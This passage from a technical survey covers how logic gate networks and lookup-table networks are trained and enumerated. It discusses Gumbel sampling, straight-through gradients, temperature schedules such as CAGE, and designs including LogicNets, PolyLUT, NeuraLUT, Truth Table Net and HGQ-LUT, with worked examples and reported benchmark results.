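At τ = 0.1 almost no gradient reaches any gate, and the little that does goes to the second-ranked gate. At τ = 2 the gradient for OR is less than twice that of a gate with no weight, which keeps many gates as candidates but makes the unit slower to settle on one. The gradients' relative sizes matter more than their absolute sizes because, as An, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, the commonly used adaptive optimisers rescale gradients before each update.

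### Sampling gates with Gumbel noise

A deterministic choice can lock a unit into whichever gate started with the largest weight. One remedy is to choose the gate at random, with probabilities equal to the shares. The Gumbel-max trick draws a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each gate, computes the noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and selects the gate with the largest wᵢ + gᵢ. It therefore selects gate i with probability e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ), whatever the temperature τ. The backward pass uses the softmax of (wᵢ + gᵢ)/τ.

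With shares of 0.6 for AND and 0.4 for OR, the unit runs AND in 60% of training passes and OR in 40%. On the input (1, 0) its output averages 0.4, as in the soft mixture, but the next layer receives a 0 or a 1 each time. The finished network has no noise and always runs AND, so on this input training and final use disagree in 40% of passes. If the share of AND grows to 0.99, they disagree in 1%. Sampling therefore removes the mismatch only as one table's share approaches 1, whereas deterministically choosing the table with the largest share avoids it from the first step.

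### Gradients from other addresses

In the hard lookups of Bacellar and colleagues, each row has a trained number, and the sign of the addressed row's number determines the bit that the next layer receives. The gradient for the rows is 1 at the addressed row and 0 at every other row.

Their first solution for the inputs is a finite difference, which estimates the derivative for input j as the value stored at the current address with bit j set to 1 minus the value stored with bit j set to 0. This equals the derivative of the interpolation formula for row weights when all the inputs are exact bits.

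The finite difference can miss an input's effect because it flips only one bit at a time. When an AND table with the entries −1, −1, −1 and 1 is addressed at 00, flipping either bit alone leaves the output at −1. Both differences are therefore 0 and neither input receives a gradient, although flipping both bits would change the output. In a six-input table, the finite difference uses only 7 of the 64 rows, the addressed row and its six neighbours.

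The extended finite difference uses all of them. For a table U at address a, it estimates the derivative for input j as

Σₖ s(k) · U(k) / (H(k, a) + 1)

The sum runs over every address k, and s(k) is +1 if bit j of k is 1 and −1 if it is 0. H counts the positions other than j in which k differs from a. The formula adds up the differences between paired rows that differ only in bit j, giving less weight to pairs further from the current address. For the AND table at 00, the near pair contributes 0 and the far pair contributes (1 − (−1))/2 = 1. Both inputs now receive a gradient of 1, so training can move them towards 11 together.

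The far pairs can also distort the estimate. The earlier near-XOR table, with entries −0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.6, has plain differences of 1.2 and −1.0 at the address 10. The extended version gives 0.6 and −0.3, because flipping one input of XOR has opposite effects depending on the other input. A six-input table has 32 such pairs for each input. The pair that gives the effect of a flip at the current address has a weight of 1 out of a total of 10.5, so the estimate can have the wrong sign for that flip.

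The method nevertheless trains useful networks. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2026) used it to train controllers for simulated robots that learn to move by trial and error. The controllers had two layers of about 1,024 six-input tables. Their median score over ten trained models per task was close to that of ordinary floating-point networks on four of five tasks. On a humanoid robot, for example, the tables scored about 6,100 and the floating-point networks about 6,200. On the fifth task, a running robot called HalfCheetah, the tables scored about 7,500 and the floating-point networks about 11,500. A network with 16,384 tables per layer and finer input thresholds raised the tables' score to more than 10,300, which suggests that the tables first scored low because the network had too little capacity, not because the gradient was unusable.

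Evidence for deeper networks is limited. Bacellar and colleagues used three or five layers for tabular data, and Mommen and colleagues note that that work includes no analysis of deep networks.

Rows that no example addresses stay untrained here too. Bacellar and colleagues add a penalty on the table's Walsh coefficients, which they expect to make such a row agree with its neighbours. But as they define it, the penalty covers all the coefficients equally, and by Parseval's identity the sum of their squares is proportional to the sum of the squared entries. It therefore shrinks every row towards zero, whether or not the row agrees with its neighbours.

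### Faster training with noise, and the curvature explanation

Yousefi and colleagues compared sampled gates with the ordinary soft mixture on CIFAR-10, using networks of 12 layers with 256,000 units each. The network with sampled gates reached the baseline's best discrete accuracy in 4.75 times fewer steps. Each step took about 5% longer, so training was 4.5 times faster in real time. The discretisation gap shrank by 98%. As depth increased from 6 to 12 layers, the baseline's gap grew, while the gap with sampled gates stayed small.

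Yousefi and colleagues also used the entropy of each unit's shares to count units that had not settled on a gate. Entropy is 0 when one gate holds the whole share and about 2.77 when all 16 hold equal shares. A new unit with random weights averages about 2.27. They called a unit unused if its entropy was still within or above the range covering 95% of new units. In the baseline, 49.81% of units were unused, mostly in the early layers, compared with 0.00% under sampling. An "unused" unit still affects the output because rounding assigns it a gate, but training has had little influence on which one.

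The baseline was still improving when it reached the 48-hour limit. Some of its undecided units might have settled with more time, so the figures for this training budget may not reflect the best that soft training can achieve.

Yousefi and colleagues explain the improvement through the curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply around the trained weights, a small change such as rounding can do much damage, whereas in a flat region it does little. They argue that noise steers training towards flat regions, and they support this with a lemma about the average loss under Gumbel noise:

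E[L(softmax((w + g)/τ))] = L(softmax(w/τ)) + (π²/12τ²) · tr(H) + O(τ⁻³)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scaled weights w/τ. Its trace, tr(H), is the sum of the curvature along all 16 directions. The proof expands the loss to second order around w/τ. The noise has the same mean for every gate, and adding the same amount to all the weights does not change a softmax, so the mean drops out. Multiplying the noise's variance, π²/6, by the ½ from the second-order term and by 1/τ² gives the coefficient in the lemma. Minimizing the average loss therefore also penalizes curvature, and the penalty is stronger at low temperatures, since the coefficient is about 0.2 at τ = 2 and about 82 at τ = 0.1.

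The lemma leaves out terms of order 1/τ³, which are negligible only when τ is large. At τ = 0.1, 1/τ² is 100 and 1/τ³ is 1,000, so the omitted terms could outweigh the curvature term at the small values of τ where the explanation predicts the most smoothing. The lemma also assumes a soft forward pass, but the networks in the main experiment ran single gates.

The measurements give mixed support. The estimated trace fell as the temperature fell, as predicted. But the estimates were negative, so the loss curved downwards on balance, which fits poorly with a flat minimum. Yousefi and colleagues attribute the negative values to many small negative terms that remain when the large ones vanish. The gap also stayed small throughout their temperature sweep from 0.01 to 2, even at τ = 2, where the noise should smooth very little. A hard forward pass would keep the gap small at every temperature even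 if curvature had no effect.

To separate the two causes, Yousefi and colleagues ran the noise without the straight-through step, so that each unit produced a mixture with noisy shares. This network had a smaller gap than the baseline and learned slightly faster than the full method, but adding the straight-through step narrowed the gap further. They did not run the remaining combination, a hard forward pass without noise.

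### Separating the hard pass from the noise

Kim ran all four combinations of hard or soft forward pass with or without noise. Kim first splits the discretisation gap into two parts:

training-mode accuracy − final accuracy = selection gap + computation gap

The selection gap is the accuracy lost by replacing the unit's training-time output with its top gate's output, while the gates still use their soft formulas. The computation gap is the accuracy lost by then replacing the soft formulas with Boolean gates that round their inputs at 0.5. With a = b = 0.7, for example, soft AND gives 0.49 and Boolean AND gives 1. If the network's inputs are bits, the two kinds of gate agree and the computation gap is zero. Kim therefore reduced each MNIST pixel to one bit, so that any gap had to come from selection.

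The networks had six layers of 64,000 units, and Kim trained each version with three random seeds. At τ = 2, the selection gaps in percentage points were:

| Forward pass | Noise | Largest gap during training | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture | None | 24 | 0.6 |
| Soft mixture | Gumbel | 40 | 2.1 |
| Hard choice | None | 0 | 0 |
| Hard choice | Gumbel | 1.1 | 0.0 |

The hard choice without noise has zero gap by definition, because training and final use run the same gates. The two noisy versions draw the same noise, but the gap peaks at 40 points for the soft mixture and at 1.1 for the hard choice, so noise alone cannot account for the hard choice's small gap. However, the noisy soft mixture's gap varied so much between seeds that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.093).

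The peak gaps of 24 and 40 points are also temporary. Even in the worst version, most of the gap had closed by the end of training, so the peaks matter mainly to someone who stops early or monitors progress by soft accuracy.

Kim also measured the percentage of units in which one gate had a share above 0.9, this time at τ = 1. Across layers, it was 84–93% with the hard choice, 75–96% with the plain soft mixture and only 45–66% with the noisy soft mixture. On this task, then, soft units readily settle on one gate without noise, and adding noise keeps many of them from doing so.

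The hard choice without noise also trained faster, reaching 90% accuracy in about 500 steps, while the noisy soft mixture needed between 15,000 and 38,000. Kim presents this as contradicting the claim that noise speeds up training. But the results are compatible, because the two versions differ in forward pass as well as noise, and Yousefi and colleagues measured the time to match a baseline's best accuracy on a harder dataset.

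Later work confirms that hard training can work without noise. Mommen and colleagues selected both the gates and their connections by largest weight and trained networks of up to ten layers without losing accuracy. An and colleagues trained networks of up to 150 layers, also using the same circuit in training and in use. Both groups initialized their units with a bias towards copying an input, and Mommen and colleagues also raised the learning rate and removed the two constant gates, so the hard forward pass was only part of the method. An and colleagues also found that extra layers in randomly wired networks were not useful even when updates were stable.

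### When sampling fails, and CAGE

In Kim's experiments, sampled gates were much less accurate at low temperatures. On MNIST, accuracy was about 98% at temperatures of 0.5 and above but fell to about 50% at τ = 0.05. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 18.9%, where guessing would give 10%. The hard choice without noise stayed above 97% on MNIST at every temperature.

Kim's explanation is that a low temperature concentrates the gradient on whichever gate the noise selected, so an early bad choice reinforces itself. The gradient formula suggests a further cause. When one noisy share is close to 1, ȳ nearly equals the selected gate's output, and the gradient almost vanishes for every gate, including the selected one. Only units with a near tie between gates learn anything, so the weights stay small. Because the sampling probabilities depend on the weights and not on τ, gates are still sampled almost at random.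 This would also explain why the final networks, which run without noise, were up to 59 points more accurate than the same networks in training mode.

Yousefi and colleagues still reached 54.7% on CIFAR-10 when sampling at τ = 0.01, compared with a best of 57.8% at τ = 1. But training at τ = 0.01 took 972,000 steps to come within one point of its maximum, and Kim stopped after 60,000. Kim's collapse may therefore partly be very slow learning, although the two studies also used different learning rates and batch sizes.

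Kim's remedy, Confidence-Adaptive Gradient Estimation (CAGE), sets the backward temperature from the state of the network. At each step it averages the largest share over all units and smooths this average over time to give a confidence c. With 16 gates, c can range from 1/16 to 1, and the temperature is

τ = 3 − 2.5 · (c − 1/16) / (1 − 1/16)

At c = 0.25 this gives a backward temperature of 2.5, which spreads the gradient over many gates. At c = 0.9 the temperature is about 0.77, which helps the leading gates extend their lead. The forward pass does not depend on the backward temperature, so the schedule still guarantees a zero selection gap when the choice is deterministic.

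With CAGE, sampled gates reached at least 98.2% on MNIST and 58.0% on CIFAR-10 in every run of the temperature sweep. This stability is partly expected, since CAGE computes the temperature itself. CAGE also improves accuracy little over a well-chosen fixed temperature. At their best settings on CIFAR-10, all four original versions, including both soft ones, scored between 58.0% and 58.4%. On this evidence, a hard forward pass makes training faster and easier to monitor, and CAGE removes the need to search for the right temperature, but neither makes the finished network noticeably more accurate.

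### Does noise narrow the gap or widen it?

The two studies disagree about a soft mixture with noise. Yousefi and colleagues found that noise narrowed the gap, and Kim concludes that it widens it. Their set-ups differed in almost every respect:

| | Yousefi and colleagues | Kim, MNIST | Kim, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| Units per layer | 256,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
| Temperature | 1 | 0.05–2 | 0.05–2 |
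| Training steps | about 1.3 million | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Batch size | 128 | 512 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Kim's conclusion rests on MNIST, and the CIFAR-10 results in the appendix of the same paper point the other way. These are the largest gaps during training for the six-layer soft networks, in percentage points:

| Dataset | τ | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
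| MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 17 |
| MNIST | 2 | 24 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 9 | 0.4 |

On CIFAR-10 at τ = 2, noise removed nearly the whole gap, in agreement with Yousefi and colleagues. Kim suggests that a harder task forces units to settle on particular gates, so there is less to gain from keeping a mixture of gates. That could explain why the noisy mixture has a small gap on CIFAR-10, but not why the mixture without noise has a larger one.

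Depth and temperature probably explain part of the remaining difference. Without noise, Kim's largest CIFAR-10 gap at τ = 2 rose from 0.5 points with four layers to 1.5 with five and 9 with six. At τ = 1, Kim's six-layer networks had almost no gap to narrow, whereas the 12-layer baseline of Yousefi and colleagues had a clear one. Noise may help when a deep or high-temperature mixture fails to settle by itself, but do harm when the mixture would have settled anyway, as on MNIST. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it rests on one noise ablation and three seeds per setting.

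A direct test would train all four combinations on both datasets, with 6 and 12 layers and temperatures of 1 and 2, keeping the width, learning rate and batch size fixed. Each run would have to continue until the soft baseline stopped improving, and the results would include the final gap as well as the peak. Measuring how close each unit had come to a single gate would show whether noise narrows the gap by moving units towards one gate or by making the loss less sensitive to the choice of gate.

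A sharper test of the curvature explanation is to replace the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise of the same variance, π²/6. To second order, the lemma depends only on the variance of the noise and on its mean being the same for every gate, so Gaussian noise should narrow the gap of a soft mixture about as much as Gumbel noise does. If it did not, the curvature term could not be the main reason Gumbel noise narrows the gap.

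### Separate temperatures and the variety of gates

Gumbel sampling fixes the amount of randomness in the forward pass, since the temperature affects only the gradient. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (Shah, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate temperature for each pass. The forward pass samples a gate from the softmax of the weights divided by a forward temperature, and the backward pass computes the gradient from the softmax of the same weights divided by a backward temperature. The forward temperature controls how often a unit samples a gate other than the one with the largest weight, and the backward temperature controls how widely the gradient spreads over the gates.

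The best setting Shah and colleagues found for a logic gate network of four layers with 12,000 units each on CIFAR-10 was a forward temperature of 0.1 and a backward temperature of 2.0. The low forward temperature turns shares of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.983 and 0.017, so the units choose almost deterministically. The higher backward temperature ensures that gates that rarely run still receive a gradient. This network learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy than networks trained with three standard straight-through estimators, including Gumbel sampling. Shah and colleagues tuned one temperature first and then the other, so a better pair may exist.

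The same network also used the 16 gate types most evenly. That alone is weak evidence of learning, because units with random weights would spread evenly too, but this network also had the highest accuracy.

The training method thus affects which tables a reader of the trained network has to interpret. Yousefi and colleagues found a more even mix of gates under sampling than under soft training in every layer but the last, where many units had become the constant 1, which only adds a fixed amount to one class's score. Kim found that XOR and its negation each made up about 11% of units after hard training without noise, against 6–8% with the other methods. Soft and noisy training favoured gates that copy or invert a single input. These are easy to trace, whereas interpreting the output of an XOR requires knowing both of its inputs.

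## Training a small network inside each unit and enumerating it

Enumeration trains a small real-valued function inside each unit instead of the table's contents, and lists the function's outputs afterwards.

### From a trained unit to a table

Umuroglu and colleagues laid out the procedure for LogicNets, and most later designs keep its steps and change what goes inside the unit:

1. Choose a small fan-in F and connect each unit to F outputs of the previous layer. LogicNets picks these connections at random and never changes them.
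2. Place a quantiser at each unit's inputs and outputs. A quantiser rounds a real number to one of 2^β allowed levels, so that β bits can encode it.
3. Keep the weights and all intermediate values inside the unit as ordinary real numbers.
4. Train the whole network by backpropagation.
5. Run each trained unit on all 2^(βF) combinations of input values and store the outputs.

As an example, take a unit with three binary inputs, weights of 2, 1 and 1, and a threshold of 2. It outputs 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2:

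| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The output is 1 in all four rows with x₁ = 1 and in the row 011, so the unit computes "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃". Weights of 2.1, 1.3 and 0.9 with the same threshold would give the same eight rows. The table leaves out any detail of the weights that doesn't affect the output, so two units with different weights may have the same table. If the first weight of the original unit fell to 1.9, only the row 100 would change, and the rule would become "at least two of the three".

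### When the table is exact, and what it costs

Enumeration is exact if the unit's output depends only on its own discrete inputs and the table covers every combination of them. Batch normalisation rescales a unit's sums by their average and spread. During training it takes these statistics from the current batch, so the same inputs can give different outputs in different batches. After training it uses fixed statistics, and the enumeration has to use the same ones. Umuroglu and colleagues simulated the circuits they generated from their tables and got the same results as from the trained network.

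The finished tables therefore have the same accuracy as the network at the end of training, with no discretisation gap. Rounding to a few bits can still reduce accuracy compared with an unrestricted network, but the rounding happens during training, when the weights can adapt to it.

The price is the familiar growth in the number of rows:

| Inputs to one unit | Input bits | Rows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 binary inputs | 3 | 8 |
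| 6 inputs of 2 bits | 12 | 4,096 |
| 5 inputs of 3 bits | 15 | 32,768 |
| 5 inputs of 4 bits | 20 | 1,048,576 |

Umuroglu and colleagues used at most 15 input bits per unit. Filling in the table is fast because each row takes a single run of a tiny function, so the practical limits are storing the table and understanding it. A designer can use 12 bits for twelve binary inputs or for three four-bit inputs. In the LogicNets experiments, more bits per value gave higher accuracy for the same number of units, while adding units helped one-bit networks only slightly and the others hardly at all. But binary inputs make the table easier to read, because each row is then a combination of yes-or-no conditions.

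Enumeration also uses the function inside the unit to fill in rows that never occurred in training, whereas direct learning leaves them at their random starting values. If the combination 011 never occurred in the example unit's training data, the weights learned from the other rows would still determine its output. That output is an extrapolation and may be wrong, and the finished table does not show which rows occurred in training.

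The learned tables are also much simpler than their size suggests. For one network with 14-bit tables, Umuroglu and colleagues estimated that an arbitrary table would take 682 six-input tables to build. After automatic logic simplification, the trained units needed between 10 and 262.

### The discrete step moves to the borders

Gradients are exact inside a unit, but the quantisers between units still need the straight-through estimator. In *KANELÉ*, a design with one-input tables, Hoang, Gupta and Harris (2025) write this estimator as ∂q(x)/∂x ≈ 1, where q is the quantiser.

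Suppose the example unit receives the input 010, so its sum is 1 and its output is 0. Suppose also that dL/dy = −1, so a larger output would lower the loss. With a straight-through derivative of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each update raises the second weight by 0.1 and lowers the threshold by 0.1. After five updates both equal 1.5, the output for 010 changes to 1, and the unit computes "x₁ or x₂".

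In a table with one trained number per row, the five updates would have changed only that row. Here they also moved the other seven rows closer to the threshold or further from it, though none crossed it. Because training on one row also moves the others, a unit can generalise from the rows it has seen, but an update meant for one row can flip another.

### How many tables a weighted sum can reach

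LogicNets places an ordinary weighted neuron inside each unit. With binary inputs and a binary output, such a neuron can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold, so it cannot compute most tables. For example, it cannot compute "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄". Outputting 1 on 1100 and 0011 requires w₁ + w₂ ≥ t and w₃ + w₄ ≥ t, so the four weights must add up to at least 2t. But outputting 0 on 1010 and 0101 requires w₁ + w₃ < t and w₂ + w₄ < t, so the same weights must add up to less than 2t.

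| Binary inputs | All tables | Tables a weighted sum can reach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

The figure for four inputs is small enough to check by hand. Start with the tables that depend on all four inputs. Inverting every input that has a negative weight turns a threshold table into a monotone one, in which switching an input on never switches the output off. There are 114 monotone tables that depend on all four inputs, and no choice of weights produces 18 of them:

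- 3 have the form "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄".
- 3 have the same form with AND and OR exchanged.
- 12 have the form "x₁ and x₂, or x₂ and x₃, or x₃ and x₄".

Each of the remaining 96 yields 16 tables, one for each choice of which inputs to invert, giving 1,536 tables. Another 346 threshold tables ignore at least one input: 2 are constant, 8 copy or invert one input, 48 depend on two inputs and 288 depend on three. The total is 1,882.

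The restriction helps a reader because each input to a threshold table can push the output in only one direction, towards 1 or towards 0, whatever the other inputs are. The same holds for inputs of several bits, as long as the unit's activation function never decreases. A network can still compute XOR by combining several such units, but the XOR is then spread over several tables.

### A polynomial inside the unit

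A table has the same number of rows whatever function fills it, so a designer can put a more flexible function inside the unit without enlarging the table. *PolyLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2023) replaces the weighted sum of the inputs with a weighted sum of all their products up to a chosen degree D. For two inputs and D = 2, these products are 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². A single unit can then compute XOR, for instance as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ with a threshold of 0.5. At D = 1 the design is identical to LogicNets.

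A unit with F inputs and degree D has (F + D)! / (F! D!) such products. With six inputs, this gives 7 trainable weights at degree 1, 28 at degree 2 and 210 at degree 4. For binary inputs, x² = x, so only 22 of the 28 products at degree 2 are distinct. A polynomial whose degree equals the number of binary inputs can represent every table, and one degree less is almost enough. With four inputs, degree 3 can represent all but two of the 65,536 tables. The exceptions are the table that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and its negation.

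Jet tagging, a benchmark from the particle physics laboratory CERN, involves sorting sprays of particles into five types from 16 measured properties. Andronic and Constantinides tested polynomials of degrees 1 to 6 on this task. They started from a five-layer LogicNets network, whose units read four three-bit inputs, and removed hidden layers one at a time. Going from degree 1 to degree 2 consistently lowered the training loss. Higher degrees lowered it less consistently, and their test accuracies were even less predictable. Andronic and Constantinides suggest that high-degree polynomials are harder to train and may overfit.

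The flexible units made up for missing layers. A two-layer network with degree 3 reached 71.79%, and a four-layer network with degree 1 reached 71.78%. Someone tracing a decision through the two-layer network has fewer intermediate values to interpret, although each table may hold a more complicated function.

### A multilayer network inside the unit

*NeuraLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2024) puts a multilayer network inside each unit. A wide enough network can represent any table, because it can use one hidden neuron for each row. With three binary inputs, for example, max(0, x₂ + x₃ − x₁ − 1) is 1 on the row 011 and 0 on the other seven. Adding the outputs of the neurons for the rows that should output 1 gives the desired table.

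The networks in the experiments were much smaller than this construction requires. For MNIST, each unit read six two-bit inputs and contained a four-layer network with a hidden width of 16. By the paper's formulas, such a network has 802 weights and constants, while its table has 4,096 rows of two output bits each. There is no guarantee that a network of this size can produce every such table, and training may not find the tables it can produce.

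A network made of such units is deep. Five layers of units with four inner layers each make 20 layers of weights, although only five of them end in a quantiser. The straight-through estimate therefore enters at five layers instead of 20, but the exact gradients inside the units can still shrink towards zero on their way back. To counter this, Andronic and Constantinides added skip connections, which carry a signal around a group of layers:

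F(x) = G(x) + R(x)

G is the group of layers, and R is a single weighted sum plus a constant. The derivative of F is the sum of the derivatives of G and R. If all the hidden neurons in G output 0 for some input, no gradient passes through G, but one still passes through R. After enumeration, the skip connections are part of the table, so they do not make the finished network larger.

#### The MNIST ablation

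The 2024 paper tested how the depth of the inner networks and skip connections affect accuracy on MNIST, using ten random seeds. Every network had six layers of 256, 100, 100, 100, 100 and 10 units, so the number and size of the tables stayed the same and only the function inside each unit changed. All versions with inner networks were more accurate than the version with weighted sums. Going from three inner layers to four raised accuracy with skip connections and lowered it without them.

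The four-layer network without skip connections can represent everything, or nearly everything, that the three-layer one can. Its lower accuracy therefore suggests that it is harder to train, and that being able to represent more tables helps only if gradient descent can find the useful ones.

Inner networks also made the design less sensitive to the number of units. When Andronic and Constantinides reduced the hidden layers from 256, 100, 100, 100 and 100 units to 200, 64 and 64, the error rate rose by 2.18 percentage points with inner networks and by 4.81 points with weighted sums. These figures come from the best of ten seeds, so they reflect what each design can achieve more than how it typically performs.

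Training a small network inside each unit seems to make the tables harder to read. Andronic and Constantinides note that logic simplification is less effective when the tables hold more complex functions, and they observed a milder form of the same effect as the degree of the polynomials rose. A table that a program cannot shorten will probably be hard for a person to summarise too.

#### Networks compared with polynomials

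Andronic and Constantinides compared how reliably the designs train on a toy task of separating two interleaved semicircles of points. They trained a three-layer network with weighted sums, polynomials or two-layer inner networks in its units, using three seeds for each. The inner networks separated the classes well every time. The polynomials did very well with one seed, less well with another, and worse than the weighted sums with the third.

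Three seeds on a toy task are weak evidence, and the two designs' reported accuracies on real data are closer to each other. On MNIST both reached 96%, inner networks with five layers of units and polynomials with six. A later version of PolyLUT learns which inputs each unit receives and reached 97.5%, so the choice of inputs may matter as much as the function that processes them.

### A convolutional block inside the unit

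*Truth Table Net* (Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues, 2024) applies enumeration to convolutional networks, which slide the same small function over every position of an image. Here the function is a block of two convolutions with a nonlinear step between them. The block has real-valued weights inside, binary inputs and outputs, and a straight-through estimator at its borders. One table describes the block at every position, so there are far fewer tables to study than lookups in the network.

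The block reads at most 16 bits, so its table has at most 65,536 rows. Benamira and colleagues used nine-bit blocks, with only 512 rows each, for formal verification, which means proving that no small change to an image can alter the prediction.

Their worked example has four input bits, x₀ to x₃. The first convolution applies four filters to x₀, x₁ and x₂, and then the same four filters to x₁, x₂ and x₃. Negative results become 0. The second convolution combines the eight results into one sum, and the output is 1 if that sum is positive. These are the weights:

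| Filter | Weights on the three bits | Weight at the first position | Weight at the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, −1, 3 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 6, −5, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4, 4, −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 3 | −5 | 0 |

For the input 0001, the filters receive 000 at the first position and contribute nothing. At the second position they receive 001 and give 3, 4, 0 and 3, so the sum is −5 · 3 + 4 · 4 = 1 and the output is 1. For 0101, the first position contributes 16 and the second −25, so the sum is −9 and the output is 0. Running all 16 combinations shows that the output is 1 only for 0001. The 20 weights therefore implement the rule "x₃, and none of x₀, x₁ and x₂", which a logic-minimisation algorithm can extract from the table.

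The block cannot implement every table, even with many more filters, because no filter takes both x₀ and x₃ as inputs. Once x₁ and x₂ are fixed, the final sum is a term that depends only on x₀ plus a term that depends only on x₃. The block then acts as a threshold unit with two inputs, which can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions but not XOR or its negation. Since x₁ and x₂ can be fixed in four ways, the block can implement at most 14⁴ = 38,416 of the 65,536 tables, or about 59%, compared with 2.9% for a weighted sum.

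Benamira and colleagues also measured how accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the number of bits a block reads:

| Input bits | Rows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 77.5% |
| 8 | 256 | 81.2% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 84.3% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 86.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87.8% |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 89.1% |

Each step multiplies the number of rows by 16, and the gain shrinks from 3.7 points at the first step to 1.3 at the last. These networks also begin with an ordinary real-valued convolution, which no table describes. With 12-bit blocks and four-bit weights in the final layer, accuracy was 84.63% with this first layer and 70.75% without it. The two networks also differed in size, so the first layer may not account for the whole difference. To understand the first table in the more accurate network, a reader would have to interpret the real-valued image filters that precede it.

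### Trees of small tables

Using a more expressive network inside each unit does not slow the growth of the unit's table, so several successors split one large table into smaller ones. Guo gives an example from PolyLUT-Add, a 2024 extension of PolyLUT. A single table for a unit with six two-bit inputs needs 4,096 rows. PolyLUT-Add instead uses two tables that each read three of the inputs, and a third that adds their three-bit results. Each table has 64 rows, for a total of 192. The drawback is that the unit can combine the two groups of inputs only through a sum.

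*NeuraLUT-Assemble* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2025) arranges small tables in trees. Every table contains its own trained network and can compute more than a sum. A single table with 16 two-bit inputs would have 2^32 rows, more than four billion. A tree can cover the same inputs with five four-input tables, which have 1,280 rows in total, or with 15 two-input tables, which have 240. The tree can compute fewer functions than the single table, so Andronic and Constantinides train it from scratch instead of converting a large table into a tree.

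The method also changes how units get their inputs. Training begins with dense connections and a penalty that favours a few strong inputs per unit. The method then removes the other connections and retrains the sparse network. Skip connections now run through the whole tree, from its inputs to its output.

An ablation on jet tagging compared a 16-input tree of four-input tables, a 16-input tree of two-input tables, and a 64-input tree of two-input tables:

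- Switching from four-input to two-input tables lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The 64-input tree more than recovered the loss.
- Random connections lowered accuracy in all three designs and made the results vary more between seeds. The 64-input tree suffered least, probably because it has four times as many connections to the input data.
- Removing the skip connections across the tree cost more accuracy the deeper the tree was.

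The absolute accuracies in this paper need a correction. In *HGQ-LUT*, Sun, Que and colleagues (2026) found that the official code of both NeuraLUT-Assemble and KANELÉ used the test data to select the best model during training. In NeuraLUT-Assemble, an unseeded shuffle had also let about 80% of the test samples from one jet dataset into earlier training. When Sun and colleagues fixed these problems and retrained the network, its accuracy fell from the published 76.0% to 75.5% on that dataset, and from 75.0% to 74.9% on a second jet dataset. The ablation is probably more reliable than the absolute accuracies, since its variants presumably shared the same flaws, but nobody has repeated it with the corrected code.

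A tree uses several short tables in place of one that is too long to inspect. The values passed between them have no meaning of their own, so a reader who wants the rule for the whole tree still has to combine the tables.

### One-input tables and addition

KANELÉ and HGQ-LUT avoid tables that grow exponentially with fan-in by giving every connection its own table, which has a single input of several bits. Each unit adds the outputs of its tables. With 16 inputs of six bits each, a unit needs 16 tables of 64 rows, or 1,024 rows in total. A single table over the same inputs would have 2^96 rows. The number of rows still doubles with every added bit of input precision, but it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

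Hoang and colleagues start from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection has a learnable curve instead of a single weight. The curve is a weighted sum of B-splines, which are smooth, piecewise polynomial bumps. After training, their method, KANELÉ, evaluates each curve at every quantised input value and stores the results in a table. Each table contributes independently to a sum, so the method can also remove any connection whose curve stays close to zero.

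A person can plot a one-input table and see how the input affects the sum. Hoang and colleagues trained a controller made of such tables for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. It has only one layer, with 17 inputs and six outputs, so each motor command comes from the sum of 17 curves. Its average score over five seeds was 2,762 with eight-bit values and 2,339 without quantisation, while an ordinary network with about five times as many parameters scored 1,676. Kresse and Lampert's table networks scored far higher than all of these on the same robot, but with a different training set-up.

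Quantising and pruning the curves had little effect on accuracy on most of the classification tasks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in either direction on three small benchmarks, but fell from 97.9% to 96.3% on MNIST. The MNIST network reads each pixel as one bit, and a table with a one-bit input has only two entries, f(0) and f(1). Its output is f(0) + (f(1) − f(0)) · x, a constant plus a weight times the input. On binary inputs, the curves are therefore equivalent to ordinary weights, and a unit can represent no more tables than a LogicNets unit can. Heavy pruning may also explain part of the loss, and the published comparison does not separate its effect from that of binary inputs.

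#### Faster training in HGQ-LUT

Sun and colleagues use the same additive structure, but place a small network with one hidden layer behind each connection. One layer is enough because a function of one input is easy to approximate. A graphics processor can compute all these networks together as one large matrix operation. On a jet-tagging task, one training step took 0.83 milliseconds, compared with 112 for KANELÉ and 164 for NeuraLUT-Assemble with the same hardware and batch size. An ordinary network took 0.41 milliseconds. The models differed in size, so the ratios are only approximate, but they suggest that enumeration need not make training slow.

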